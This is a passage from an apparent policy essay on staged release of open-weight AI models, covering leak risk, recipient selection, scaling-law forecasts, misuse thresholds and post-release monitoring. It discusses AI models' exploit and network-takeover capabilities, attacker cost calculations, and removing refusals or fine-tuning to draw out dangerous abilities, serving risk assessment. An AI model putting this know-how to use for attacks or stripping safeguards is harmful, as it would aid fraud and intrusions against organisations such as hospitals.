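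The developer can quantify this risk. In the earlier example, publishing a safe model gains 10 units and publishing a dangerous one loses 90. If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, publishing it loses 10 units on average compared with withholding it. An 18% chance of a leak therefore means an expected loss of 1.8 units, and a 63% chance means 6.3. The recipients' likely findings or defences should be worth more than that loss. If the developer would regard a leak as a catastrophe, it is too early to send anyone the weights.

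*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends giving weights only to researchers whose work requires them. A developer could also put a different watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, in each recipient's copy. If the watermark remained in a leaked copy, the developer could trace the leak to its source, which might make recipients more careful. Tracing the leak would not recover the weights. Casper and colleagues also note that designers still struggle to make watermarks both hard to remove and hard to notice.

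Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share them within their own circles, where the developer can't see it, but she still sees some value in it as a barrier. Gating seems useful for a stage of a few weeks with a handful of recipients, but a developer can't count on it to keep a model private for a year.

### Who chooses the recipients

The developer usually chooses who gets the model first, and it has reasons to prefer testers who will judge the model favorably. If a neutral staged release board, like the one described earlier, made that choice instead, testers would have less reason to soften their findings.

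Favouritism can be unintentional. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that a laboratory with more requests than it can assess may fall back on people it already knows. The paper suggests that a body with members from several interested groups could decide who gets access and how much. However, researchers may not know what to ask for, because developers have no clear incentive to reveal everything they know or suspect about their own models. The body would have the same problem unless it could demand that information.

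A company could instead give the job to its own ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* compares such a board to the committees that review research on human subjects, and says the board's usefulness would depend on its members' expertise, its resources, and whether its decisions bind the company. The company's own board would be quicker to set up than an independent body, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its choice.

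With GPT-5.6, the government had a say over each customer. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in selling to more customers, but its point about defenders is fair. A hospital that isn't among the 20 partners gets no head start, and attackers may well prefer to target it over one that does.

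Exclusion also weakens the evidence a stage produces. Solaiman observes that large AI companies are concentrated in Western countries and rarely employ the people their systems affect most. If every early tester works in English at an American company, the stage is unlikely to reveal a scam that works only in Hausa or an attack on software that only Indian banks use. The developer would have to treat those risks as untested, even if the stage turned up no problems.

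A developer can answer some of these objections without waiting for anyone to set up a board. It can publish its selection criteria, draw some recipients by lot from all qualified applicants, and promise in the contract that nobody will lose access for reporting unfavorable findings. It can also admit more people to the hosted stages than it allows to download the weights. The developer can add a tester to a hosted model at little expense and block them later, whereas each extra copy of the weights raises the chance of a leak.

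## Predicting a larger model's abilities from a smaller one

A developer who releases a small model first and watches how people use it assumes that the next model will be a somewhat better version of the same thing. If the larger model has a dangerous ability that the small one lacks entirely, nobody could have misused the small one in that way, so seeing no such misuse in the first stage is no evidence about the danger.

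This limits the detection probability. Let s be the chance that, if the larger model is dangerous, the smaller one is already good enough for people to misuse it in the same way. Monitoring that catches 90% of such misuse then has a detection probability of only 0.9 × s for the larger model. If s is 30%, the detection probability is 27%, and a stage in which monitoring finds no misuse lowers a 20% probability of danger only to about 15%. The earlier example needed a detection probability of 56%, which would require s to be at least 62%.

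OpenAI had already trained the largest GPT-2 model when it published the smallest. It could measure the larger model's abilities directly and had to extrapolate only how people would use them. A developer whose larger model is still in training has to forecast both the model's abilities and how people will use them.

### Scaling laws for training loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training loss measures how badly they do it. Researchers can forecast this quantity well. They train a series of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and read off the loss of a larger model. The most widely used formula is

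L = L₀ + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and L₀ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit. If a were 0.3, for example, tripling the parameters would cut the middle term by 28%. The training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × N × D, so tripling the parameters on the same data also triples the compute.

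*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They are harder to find among very small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With only 4 or 16 training configurations at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 they found one that extrapolated weakly, and with 256 they found an accurate one. Small models are unusually sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so careless tuning gives any forecast a bad starting point. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit compound as the forecast extends to larger models.

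### How smooth loss can produce a sudden jump

Training loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a release decision usually depends on one task. Suppose the task has 10 or 30 steps, all of which must be right, and each model in a hypothetical series makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Model | Success on one step | Success on all 10 steps | Success on all 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
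| First | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| Second | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Third | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| Fourth | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| Fifth | 97.5% | 78% | 47% |

The success rate on single steps rises gradually from model to model, but on the 30-step task the first three models rarely succeed, while the fifth succeeds almost half the time.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because a forecaster would have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the scores of five model families through each stage of the calculation. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability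 relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%. If a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 20% but raises a wrong one from 8% to 25%, it now gets the question wrong even though it has learned something.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was three-digit addition and subtraction, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

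Another of their examples shows that flat performance across model sizes can be misleading. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google later scaled PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the larger version beat chance.

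Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps came from the scoring method. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right string of digits, the jump became a gradual rise. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the small models performed above chance. Earlier tests had been too short to detect their rare successes.

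Wei answered in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei granted that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

Other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the scoring method. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and gave them 12 tests. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four, which covered examinations and mathematical word problems, they stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. The two examination tests showed the same threshold when scored by the probability of the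 correct answer, which is a continuous measure.

Chance in training can also produce a sudden jump in ability between model sizes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned to handle longer sums than those in training. The chance of learning this rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could see either a smooth rise or a jump. If a fifth of small runs would learn a skill, a developer who trains a single small model has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who trains five still has a 33% chance. These were toy models, and nobody can afford to repeat a large training run hundreds of times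 to check whether large models behave the same way.

The scoring argument is less reassuring when harm depends on complete success. An exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), for example, either gives the attacker control of the machine or doesn't. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, note that the measures policymakers care about may be discontinuous in this way. If the 30-step task in the table were breaking into a hospital's computers, the attacker's success rate would rise from 4% to 47% in two models, whatever caused the jump. The calculation exaggerates the barrier for a skilled attacker, who can repair a failed step and continue. A model's ability is also only part of what makes it a tool for harm.

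Schaeffer and colleagues' argument can still help a developer decide where to look for a warning. Someone who had measured the success rate on single steps in the first three models would have seen 60%, 80% and 90%, and could have forecast what was coming.

### How accurate recent forecasts have been

Whether such forecasts work depends heavily on the task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18, or 39%. On the others, it was noisy or erratic, stayed flat, improved suddenly or got worse. Small changes in method also mattered. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's, though the two groups had used some of the same training data. Lourie and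 colleagues concluded that investigators have to check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on it.

Apple's researchers did better under tighter control. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

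−log Q = K / Cᵅ

where Q is the score on a test, C is the training compute, and K and α are constants for that test. If a model scores 30% and α is 0.2, for instance, the formula gives 44% for a model with 6.7 times the compute. That was also the furthest they tried to see ahead. Across 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, their forecasts missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on a set of mathematical word problems.

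But they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. A developer worried about an ability that has barely appeared would have no usable scores to fit. An error of 2 points also hardly matters if the forecast is 60%, but if the forecast is 1% and the result is 3%, attackers would succeed three times as often as expected.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a model's scores over the rest of its training run from the first fifth. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a standard formula. The network also gives a range with each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. On unfamiliar model families, the standard formula's errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones, even though Hu and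 colleagues had given it the true future loss. This method suits a developer who is partway through training the larger model, but it can't replace a forecast made before that training begins.

### Finding a signal before the ability appears

When ordinary tests score an ability at zero, developers can still look for it by scoring the parts of a task, such as whether the model found the software flaw, whether it reached the vulnerable code and whether the exploit ran. They can also measure how much probability the model gives to a correct solution. A developer can use either score in place of the full task only after showing, on models that can already do the task, that the score predicts success.

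Repeating each task many times also helps. The first model in the table succeeds at the 10-step task on 0.6% of attempts, so 100 attempts would produce no successes more than half the time. About 500 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI used success rates in this way before it released GPT-4. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate over a set of programming problems and forecast GPT-4's result from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The average changed smoothly, although larger models did worse than smaller ones on some individual problems.

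If the success rate really is zero, the developer can try to bring the ability forward. Snell and colleagues took partly trained models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples of a task. The more examples a model had seen, the weaker it could be and still beat chance. They then fitted a curve to this shift,

E(n) = k(log n)ᵐ + c

where E is the training loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on n examples, and k, m and c are fitted constants. Setting n to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gave the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. On four standard tests the prediction came within 0.1 of the true loss, and in some cases it worked with models that had only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. For a dangerous task, the developer would have to collect dangerous examples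 and train a dangerous small model, so it should do this work under the same security as the weights of the large one.

A fourth approach needs no new training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier work that used the test scores of many public models to place them on a common scale of capability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues applied a related idea to thousands of models from different developers. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. An open-weight developer should care more about this score than the average, because anyone can try to improve a model after publication, and the most successful attempt may be the harmful one.

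On four of the six tests, a ceiling fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, and the share of later models that scored below it was within 2 points of the target. On difficult mathematics, the ceiling kept rising because developers were getting more out of the same amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues checked their fits on newer models, but only at sizes already covered by the earlier models. Their result therefore supports forecasts of what developers will achieve next year with today's amount of compute better than it supports forecasts about a larger model.

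### Why size is a poor measure of the step

Parameter count was already an unreliable predictor of a model's abilities in 2022. Wei and colleagues list the sizes at which three families of models first clearly beat chance on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects: 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B later outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same exam because of more and better training data.

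Much of the progress now comes from post-training. After a base model has learned to predict text, developers teach it to follow instructions and reward it for completing tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but well below it on reasoning and following instructions. Post-training can therefore improve those two skills a great deal without adding parameters.

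One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in October 2026. It has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, but Moonshot says on its Kimi blog that it used substantially more compute for post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains how Moonshot tested the model's ability to attack real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

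| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without removing cyberattack material | 90.5% |

K3 and K3.1 Pro have the same number of parameters, so parameter count would not have predicted the increase in the exploit score. General coding scores would also have been a poor guide, since the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects rose only from 56% to 61%. Removing security-related data lowered the exploit score by 9.5 points, but most of the increase remained.

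Testing during post-training could have given a better forecast. Maier reports that the exploit ability rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up that phase, so a developer who tests the model at intervals can see the trend while there is still time to act. The size of the step also doesn't determine the marginal risk. K3.1 Pro was a big step from K3 but may have added little to what attackers could already download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that by Moonshot's count a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test.

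Developers should therefore measure the size of a step by the change in the ability named in the release decision. Parameter count, training compute and post-training compute can help forecast that change, but a developer shouldn't call a release a small step just because one of them barely changed.

### Tools, extra attempts and later fine-tuning

A model's abilities can also grow after its release, and may grow more in a larger model than in a smaller one. When researchers first asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, this beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters, according to Wei and colleagues. A developer who saw no gain in a small model would have been wrong to expect none in the large one.

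A model's performance also depends on the software around it. Moonshot ran Kimi at its highest reasoning effort for its published benchmarks, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Those scores reflect both the model and the software, and someone with a better tool next year could get better results from the same weights.

Extra computation can make up for a low success rate by allowing more attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily tell success from failure, as with an exploit. A person running downloaded weights can make thousands of them without anyone noticing. On programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that success rises predictably with the number of attempts, and rises more steeply for models with more training compute. A comparison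 based on one attempt each may therefore understate how far the larger model is ahead. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a single formula for training compute and number of attempts, using smaller models and at most 32 attempts. Beyond that range, its forecasts were off by 2.8 points on average.

Fine-tuning can make an ability appear in a smaller model than it otherwise would, which Snell and colleagues used for forecasting. In their experiments, a few hundred examples were often enough. Anyone who downloads the current model and has suitable examples may therefore already be able to fine-tune it to gain an ability that the developer expects only in the next one.

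For these reasons the developer should make two forecasts, one for the model as released and one for the model after someone has removed its refusals, done some fine-tuning on the task, and given it the best available tools and many attempts. The second forecast is the relevant one for a decision about open weights, and it should still allow for tools that nobody has built yet.

### Putting the forecast in writing

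Before relying on an extrapolation method, the developer can test it on models it already has. If it has trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, it can hide the result for the largest, forecast it from the other two, and see how far off the forecast is. Two data points give a weak fit, so partly trained versions of each model are worth including.

The Cornell credibility scores for GPT-2 allow a rough check of this kind. If the score had kept rising as fast per doubling of size as it did between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter models, the largest model would have scored about 7.3 instead of 6.91. A forecast based on that trend would have overestimated the score, which is safer than underestimating it, but the error would still have been a reason to doubt the method.

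The written forecast should specify the test, the tools, the number of attempts, and any change in data or training between the two models. It should give a range rather than a single figure, and include what the developer will do if the result falls outside that range. The developer then tests the next model internally and compares the result with the forecast before publishing anything. If the forecast concerns what people will do, such as how many will fine-tune the model for fraud, the comparison has to wait until the next stage is under way.

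A hypothetical developer has published an 8-billion-parameter model and plans to publish 24-billion and 70-billion versions. The 8-billion model solves 6% of the developer's exploit tasks. The developer forecasts 10% to 18% for the 24-billion model, measures 15% and publishes it. For the 70-billion model, it forecasts 22% to 34% but measures 51%. Because the gap between the two models is much larger than forecast, what the developer learned from watching people use the 24-billion model may be a poor guide to how they would use the 70-billion one.

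A developer who forecasts ten abilities, each with a range that should contain 80% of results, should expect about two misses, so one miss is not enough reason to reject the method. If the ranges were sound and the misses independent, five or more misses would happen only about 3% of the time. But abilities tend to rise together, so misses will cluster, and five or more are likelier than that figure suggests. A surprisingly high score on the ability named in the release decision should stop the next release step, even if the other nine forecasts were perfect. A surprisingly low score should be checked, because the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do.

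After a failed forecast, the developer can take a smaller step. If its forecasts have held when compute doubled but not when it tripled, it should plan for a doubling. It may not need to train another model, because a partly trained version of the 70-billion-parameter model could serve as the intermediate stage. Du and colleagues found that models with the same data, architecture and training loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Other researchers have found models with nearly identical loss that performed quite differently, so the developer should test the partly trained version before relying on it. When the gain comes from post-training, as it did with Kimi, the intermediate version should come from partway through post-training.

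If forecasts keep failing even for slightly larger models, the developer should stop extrapolating. It would then disregard the lack of incidents during the smaller model's release when estimating the probability that the larger one is dangerous. It would base the release decision on tests of the larger model, run while the weights are still on its own servers.

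## Finding where a model becomes useful for misuse

The misuse threshold is the level of capability at which a model becomes worth using for a given harmful task. A developer who could perfectly forecast the next model's abilities still wouldn't know when people will start to misuse it, because a model can get steadily better at a harmful task while its usefulness to a wrongdoer stays near zero and then climbs quickly. This can happen without any emergent ability. People who already have a way to commit fraud or break into computers compare the model with that method, and they have little reason to switch until the model is better.

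### Tasks in which every step has to work

Gains on single steps multiply over a long task, as the earlier table of 10-step and 30-step tasks showed. A model that succeeds at each step of a 20-step break-in to a company's network with probability p finishes with probability p²⁰, which is about 1% when p is 80%, 12% when it is 90% and 36% when it is 95%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to calculate how long a task can be before a model fails more often than it succeeds. This length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the model's accuracy on each step. It comes to about 3 steps at 80% accuracy, 7 at 90%, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. For long tasks, going from 95% to 99% matters far more than going from 80% to 90%.

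The rule assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by having them keep a running total over many turns, with the plan and all the numbers supplied. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had gone wrong more than half the time. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

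The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how far AI models get in a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on this test. On a fixed budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. None of the seven took over the network, even on a larger budget. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over the network in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps on the larger budget, compared with 16 for the next best model. An evaluator who counted only completed takeovers would have recorded no progress for a year and a half, followed by a 30% success rate.

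A model that stops at step 22 is no use to a novice who can't do step 23, but a skilled attacker can complete the remaining steps. The best run before Mythos covered about six of the 14 hours of work that AISI estimated a human expert would need. A weaker model may therefore be useful to experts before it is useful to novices. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so both groups would probably need a more capable model to attack a well-defended company.

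### When it pays to switch

Suppose attackers currently pay specialists $4,000 for each successful break-in, and an attempt with the model costs $500 in computing and supervision whether or not it succeeds. These figures are invented. The costs in the table are calculated from unrounded success rates.

| Success per step | Success on all 20 steps | Cost per successful break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | $43,000 |
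| 90% | 12% | $4,100 |
| 95% | 36% | $1,400 |

Switching to the model lowers these attackers' costs once it succeeds in more than one attempt in eight, which requires a success rate of just over 90% on each step. Raising the per-step rate from 80% to 90% makes each success about ten times cheaper but still gives them no reason to use the model. Raising it from 90% to 95% cuts their costs by about two-thirds.

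Attackers who pay $10,000 would already adopt the 90% model. Because attackers' costs differ, a population of them switches more gradually than any one attacker does. Uptake becomes more sudden the more similar their costs are.

Real prices for finding security weaknesses with a model are starting to appear. AISI had a frontier model look for weaknesses in one of AISI's own computing environments. For under £150 in tokens, the model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. That figure excludes staff time, which an attacker would also need.

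A model can also catch up with the old method on quality, and attackers will then choose whichever is cheaper. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which phishing emails written by people fooled more readers than those written by GPT-3. By 2024, emails from language models worked as well as those from communications professionals, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025).

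Low prices can also make an old tactic worth using on more people. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found, in an experiment with 7,700 participants, that emails a model personalized using web searches got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. Fraudsters could always have researched each victim by hand, but for most victims the work would have cost more than it earned.

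### How the threshold moves after release

Published weights stay the same, but using them gets cheaper and easier. Commey counts a model as effectively available to someone only when they have the weights and everything else they need to use them. If they need several things at once, the model becomes effectively available on the date they get the last one.

Fake sexual images of real people followed this pattern. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tools, from Photoshop to the "nudification" programs that spread from 2017, as slow, hard to use or unconvincing, and dates the threshold to 2022. In April of that year, OpenAI released DALL-E 2. It could make nearly photorealistic images, but OpenAI offered it only as a hosted model, with filtered training data and checks on prompts and outputs. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone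 used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

Stable Diffusion's weights came out in August, and early misuse mostly targeted celebrities. In September a technique called DreamBooth let users teach the model a person's appearance from three to five photographs. Others built simple interfaces and versions trained on pornography, and soon anyone with a few photos online could become a target. A developer that studied only the first weeks after publication would have concluded that the problem was limited to famous people.

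In September 2023, 34 providers of such images drew more than 24 million visitors. An American child-protection hotline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those counts include other material, such as grooming guides, as well as images.

Hardware needs fall too. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) notes that quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, commonly cuts a model's memory needs by a factor of four to eight with little loss of quality. *The Weight Is Over* (2026) used quantization to cut the graphics memory needed by the main part of an image generator by about 60%. Another method in the same paper keeps the weights in ordinary memory and moves them to the graphics card as needed, without changing the output. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models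 as good as the world's best from six to 12 months earlier, though the lag may be somewhat longer on real work.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of this drop comes from new models that do the same work more cheaply, so the cost of running one fixed set of weights falls more slowly. On AISI's simulated networks, a tenfold larger budget per attempt improved results by up to 59% and required no extra technical skill.

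In the break-in example, suppose cheaper computing and better tools cut the cost of an attempt from $500 to $50. The threshold then falls from about 90% success per step to about 80%. For a model at 85%, the cost per successful break-in would fall from $12,900, which nobody would pay, to $1,290. A developer who can't recall the weights should therefore compare the model with where the threshold may be in a year or two. By then attackers may have better models to download, in which case the old weights would add little.

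### When uptake began in fraud and hacking

Even a fairly weak model was useful to spammers, because they need only slightly better text at almost no cost. Columbia Engineering reported in 2025 that more than half of spam emails were AI-generated. Spammers mainly used AI to fix typos and grammatical errors, and their strategies stayed much the same.

Other parts of fraud have been slower to change. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and sorted them into six stages of a fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money. Monthly mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most were in the hacking community. The community that discusses attacks on banks first mentioned AI 18 months after the release, and the money-laundering community first did so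 after 27 months. By January 2026, those two communities had mentioned AI only eight times in total. Mentions can overstate or understate actual use, but the delays suggest that a model may become useful for part of a crime long before it helps with the rest.

The clearest date for when models became useful for software exploitation is September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since that month. Attackers were combining agent software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said the agents' tools gave them no new capability. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, and the threshold in this case seems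 to have been mostly one of cost.

Early reports missed the rise in AI-assisted attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still seen no corresponding rise in exploitation. These statements may be compatible with the later one, since AI-assisted attacks could rise without much change in the total. But a developer who ended a stage in early November and relied on them would have recorded a null result two months after the rise began.

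### Demand and distribution

Some researchers think capability matters less than this account implies. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and finds little disruption from AI. Unskilled offenders got more from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools, and newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. The hard part of a criminal business is often administration, customer management and getting the money out. The paper calls laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, because a technique that works in the laboratory may not be profitable.

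Distribution matters as well. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) compared two websites that host adapted versions of Stable Diffusion. Versions labelled as deepfakes made up 8.5% of downloads on Civitai but 0.05% of monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Both sites carried versions of the same model, so the gap must come from their users, their rules or how easily people could find the files.

This is a good argument against treating a test score as a forecast of misuse, but the model still matters. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, before the rise that the NCSC reported. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for ten popular open-weight video generators, two families, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the hits in sexual communities and 40% in general ones. Search hits are a rough measure, but people with the same demand, using the same websites, clearly preferred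 some models to others.

Misuse becomes common only once demand, distribution and capability are all in place. A capable enough model may be all that is missing if demand and distribution already exist, as they did for sexual images in 2022. But even a much better model may change little if criminals still lack a way to launder the proceeds.

### Why misuse-free weak models are poor evidence

A stage without misuse can be uninformative even if the model has some of the dangerous ability. If the model is far below the threshold at which it becomes useful for misuse, the developer should expect no misuse whether or not the next model is dangerous. GPT-2 is a likely example. If people still wrote better phishing emails than GPT-3, its stronger successor, then criminals had little reason to use GPT-2 for phishing in 2019, and the lack of such campaigns was almost no evidence about later models.

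Suppose the current model is weak and there is a 20% chance that the next one is dangerous. The developer has a 2% chance of seeing apparent misuse of the current model if the next one is dangerous, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Seeing none lowers the probability that the next model is dangerous only from 20% to 19.8%. Now suppose the current model is close to the point where it becomes useful for misuse, and the two chances are 60% and 5%. Seeing none then lowers the probability from 20% to 9.5%, just under the 10% release threshold in the earlier example.

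Counting failed attempts at misuse can warn a developer of danger even while the model is weak. The logs of a hosted model might show 50 people trying and failing to break into hospital computer systems. Some of them would probably succeed with a better model, but a count of successful attacks would miss them. A lack of attempts is less informative, because people give up quickly on a tool that doesn't work.

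### Estimating where the threshold lies

The developer can start by listing the steps of the harmful task, what each costs now, and which ones the model would take over. On the dark-web forum Dread, 72% of accounts posted about only one of the six stages of fraud, which suggests that most fraudsters specialise and depend on others for the other stages. A model that writes perfect malware would save a group of these specialists a programmer's fee, but they would still have to pay someone to launder the money.

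Fraud investigators and security specialists can estimate those costs. The developer should ask each of them separately for a range, because well-informed estimates can differ a good deal. For example, AISI put the expert time for its 32-step network at 14 hours in one publication and 20 in another.

For the 20-step break-in, suppose the experts estimate that a success with the existing method costs $2,000 to $8,000 and an attempt with the model costs $250 to $1,000. The break-even success rate is then between 3% and 50% for the whole break-in, or between 84% and 97% for each step. These limits combine the most extreme estimates, so the likely range is narrower.

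The developer then has to measure the model's success rate. If it succeeds in 176 of 200 trials of single steps, the estimate is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 92%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing 20 in a row is then between 2% and 19%. Running the whole task avoids the independence assumption, but a few runs give only an imprecise estimate. The Mythos result of three successes in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports six successes in ten in later testing, and chance alone could explain the difference.

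Measurements also go out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December 2026 two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no planted flaw. Evaluators should therefore date each threshold estimate and redo it when models, tools or prices change noticeably.

### Putting a reversible stage near the threshold

In this example the model's range overlaps the threshold's, so the developer can't tell whether attackers would find the model worth using. A stage is most informative here because uptake is uncertain, but it is also risky because misuse may start during the stage. The developer should therefore use hosted access, which it can withdraw, for at least one stage in this range.

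Some series of models skip the range of threshold estimates. If a developer's models go from 75% to 98% success per step, the first will show little misuse because it isn't capable enough, and the second will be above every estimate of the threshold. The developer could fill the gap by hosting a partly trained version of the second model as the intermediate stage described earlier.

Hosting also raises the threshold. Suppose that making new accounts and evading filters adds $500 to each attempt in the break-in example. A model at 92% per step would then cost attackers about $5,300 per success, more than the $4,000 they pay now, so they would have little reason to use it. If they could download the weights, the cost would fall to about $2,650 and misuse would become worthwhile. Low prices and few filters, as in the lightly restricted fine-tuning stage described earlier, would narrow the gap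 between the hosted and downloaded costs. If that would be too dangerous, the developer shouldn't count a lack of misuse during the hosted stage as evidence that the weights are below the threshold.

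## Monitoring what people do with downloaded weights

Once people run a model on their own machines, the developer has no logs of their requests, no accounts to investigate or close, and no way to withdraw the model. A company that discovers a new kind of fraud on its hosted service in June can search its logs to see whether anyone was attempting it in April. With downloaded weights, it has to look instead for traces that users leave in public or with other organisations.

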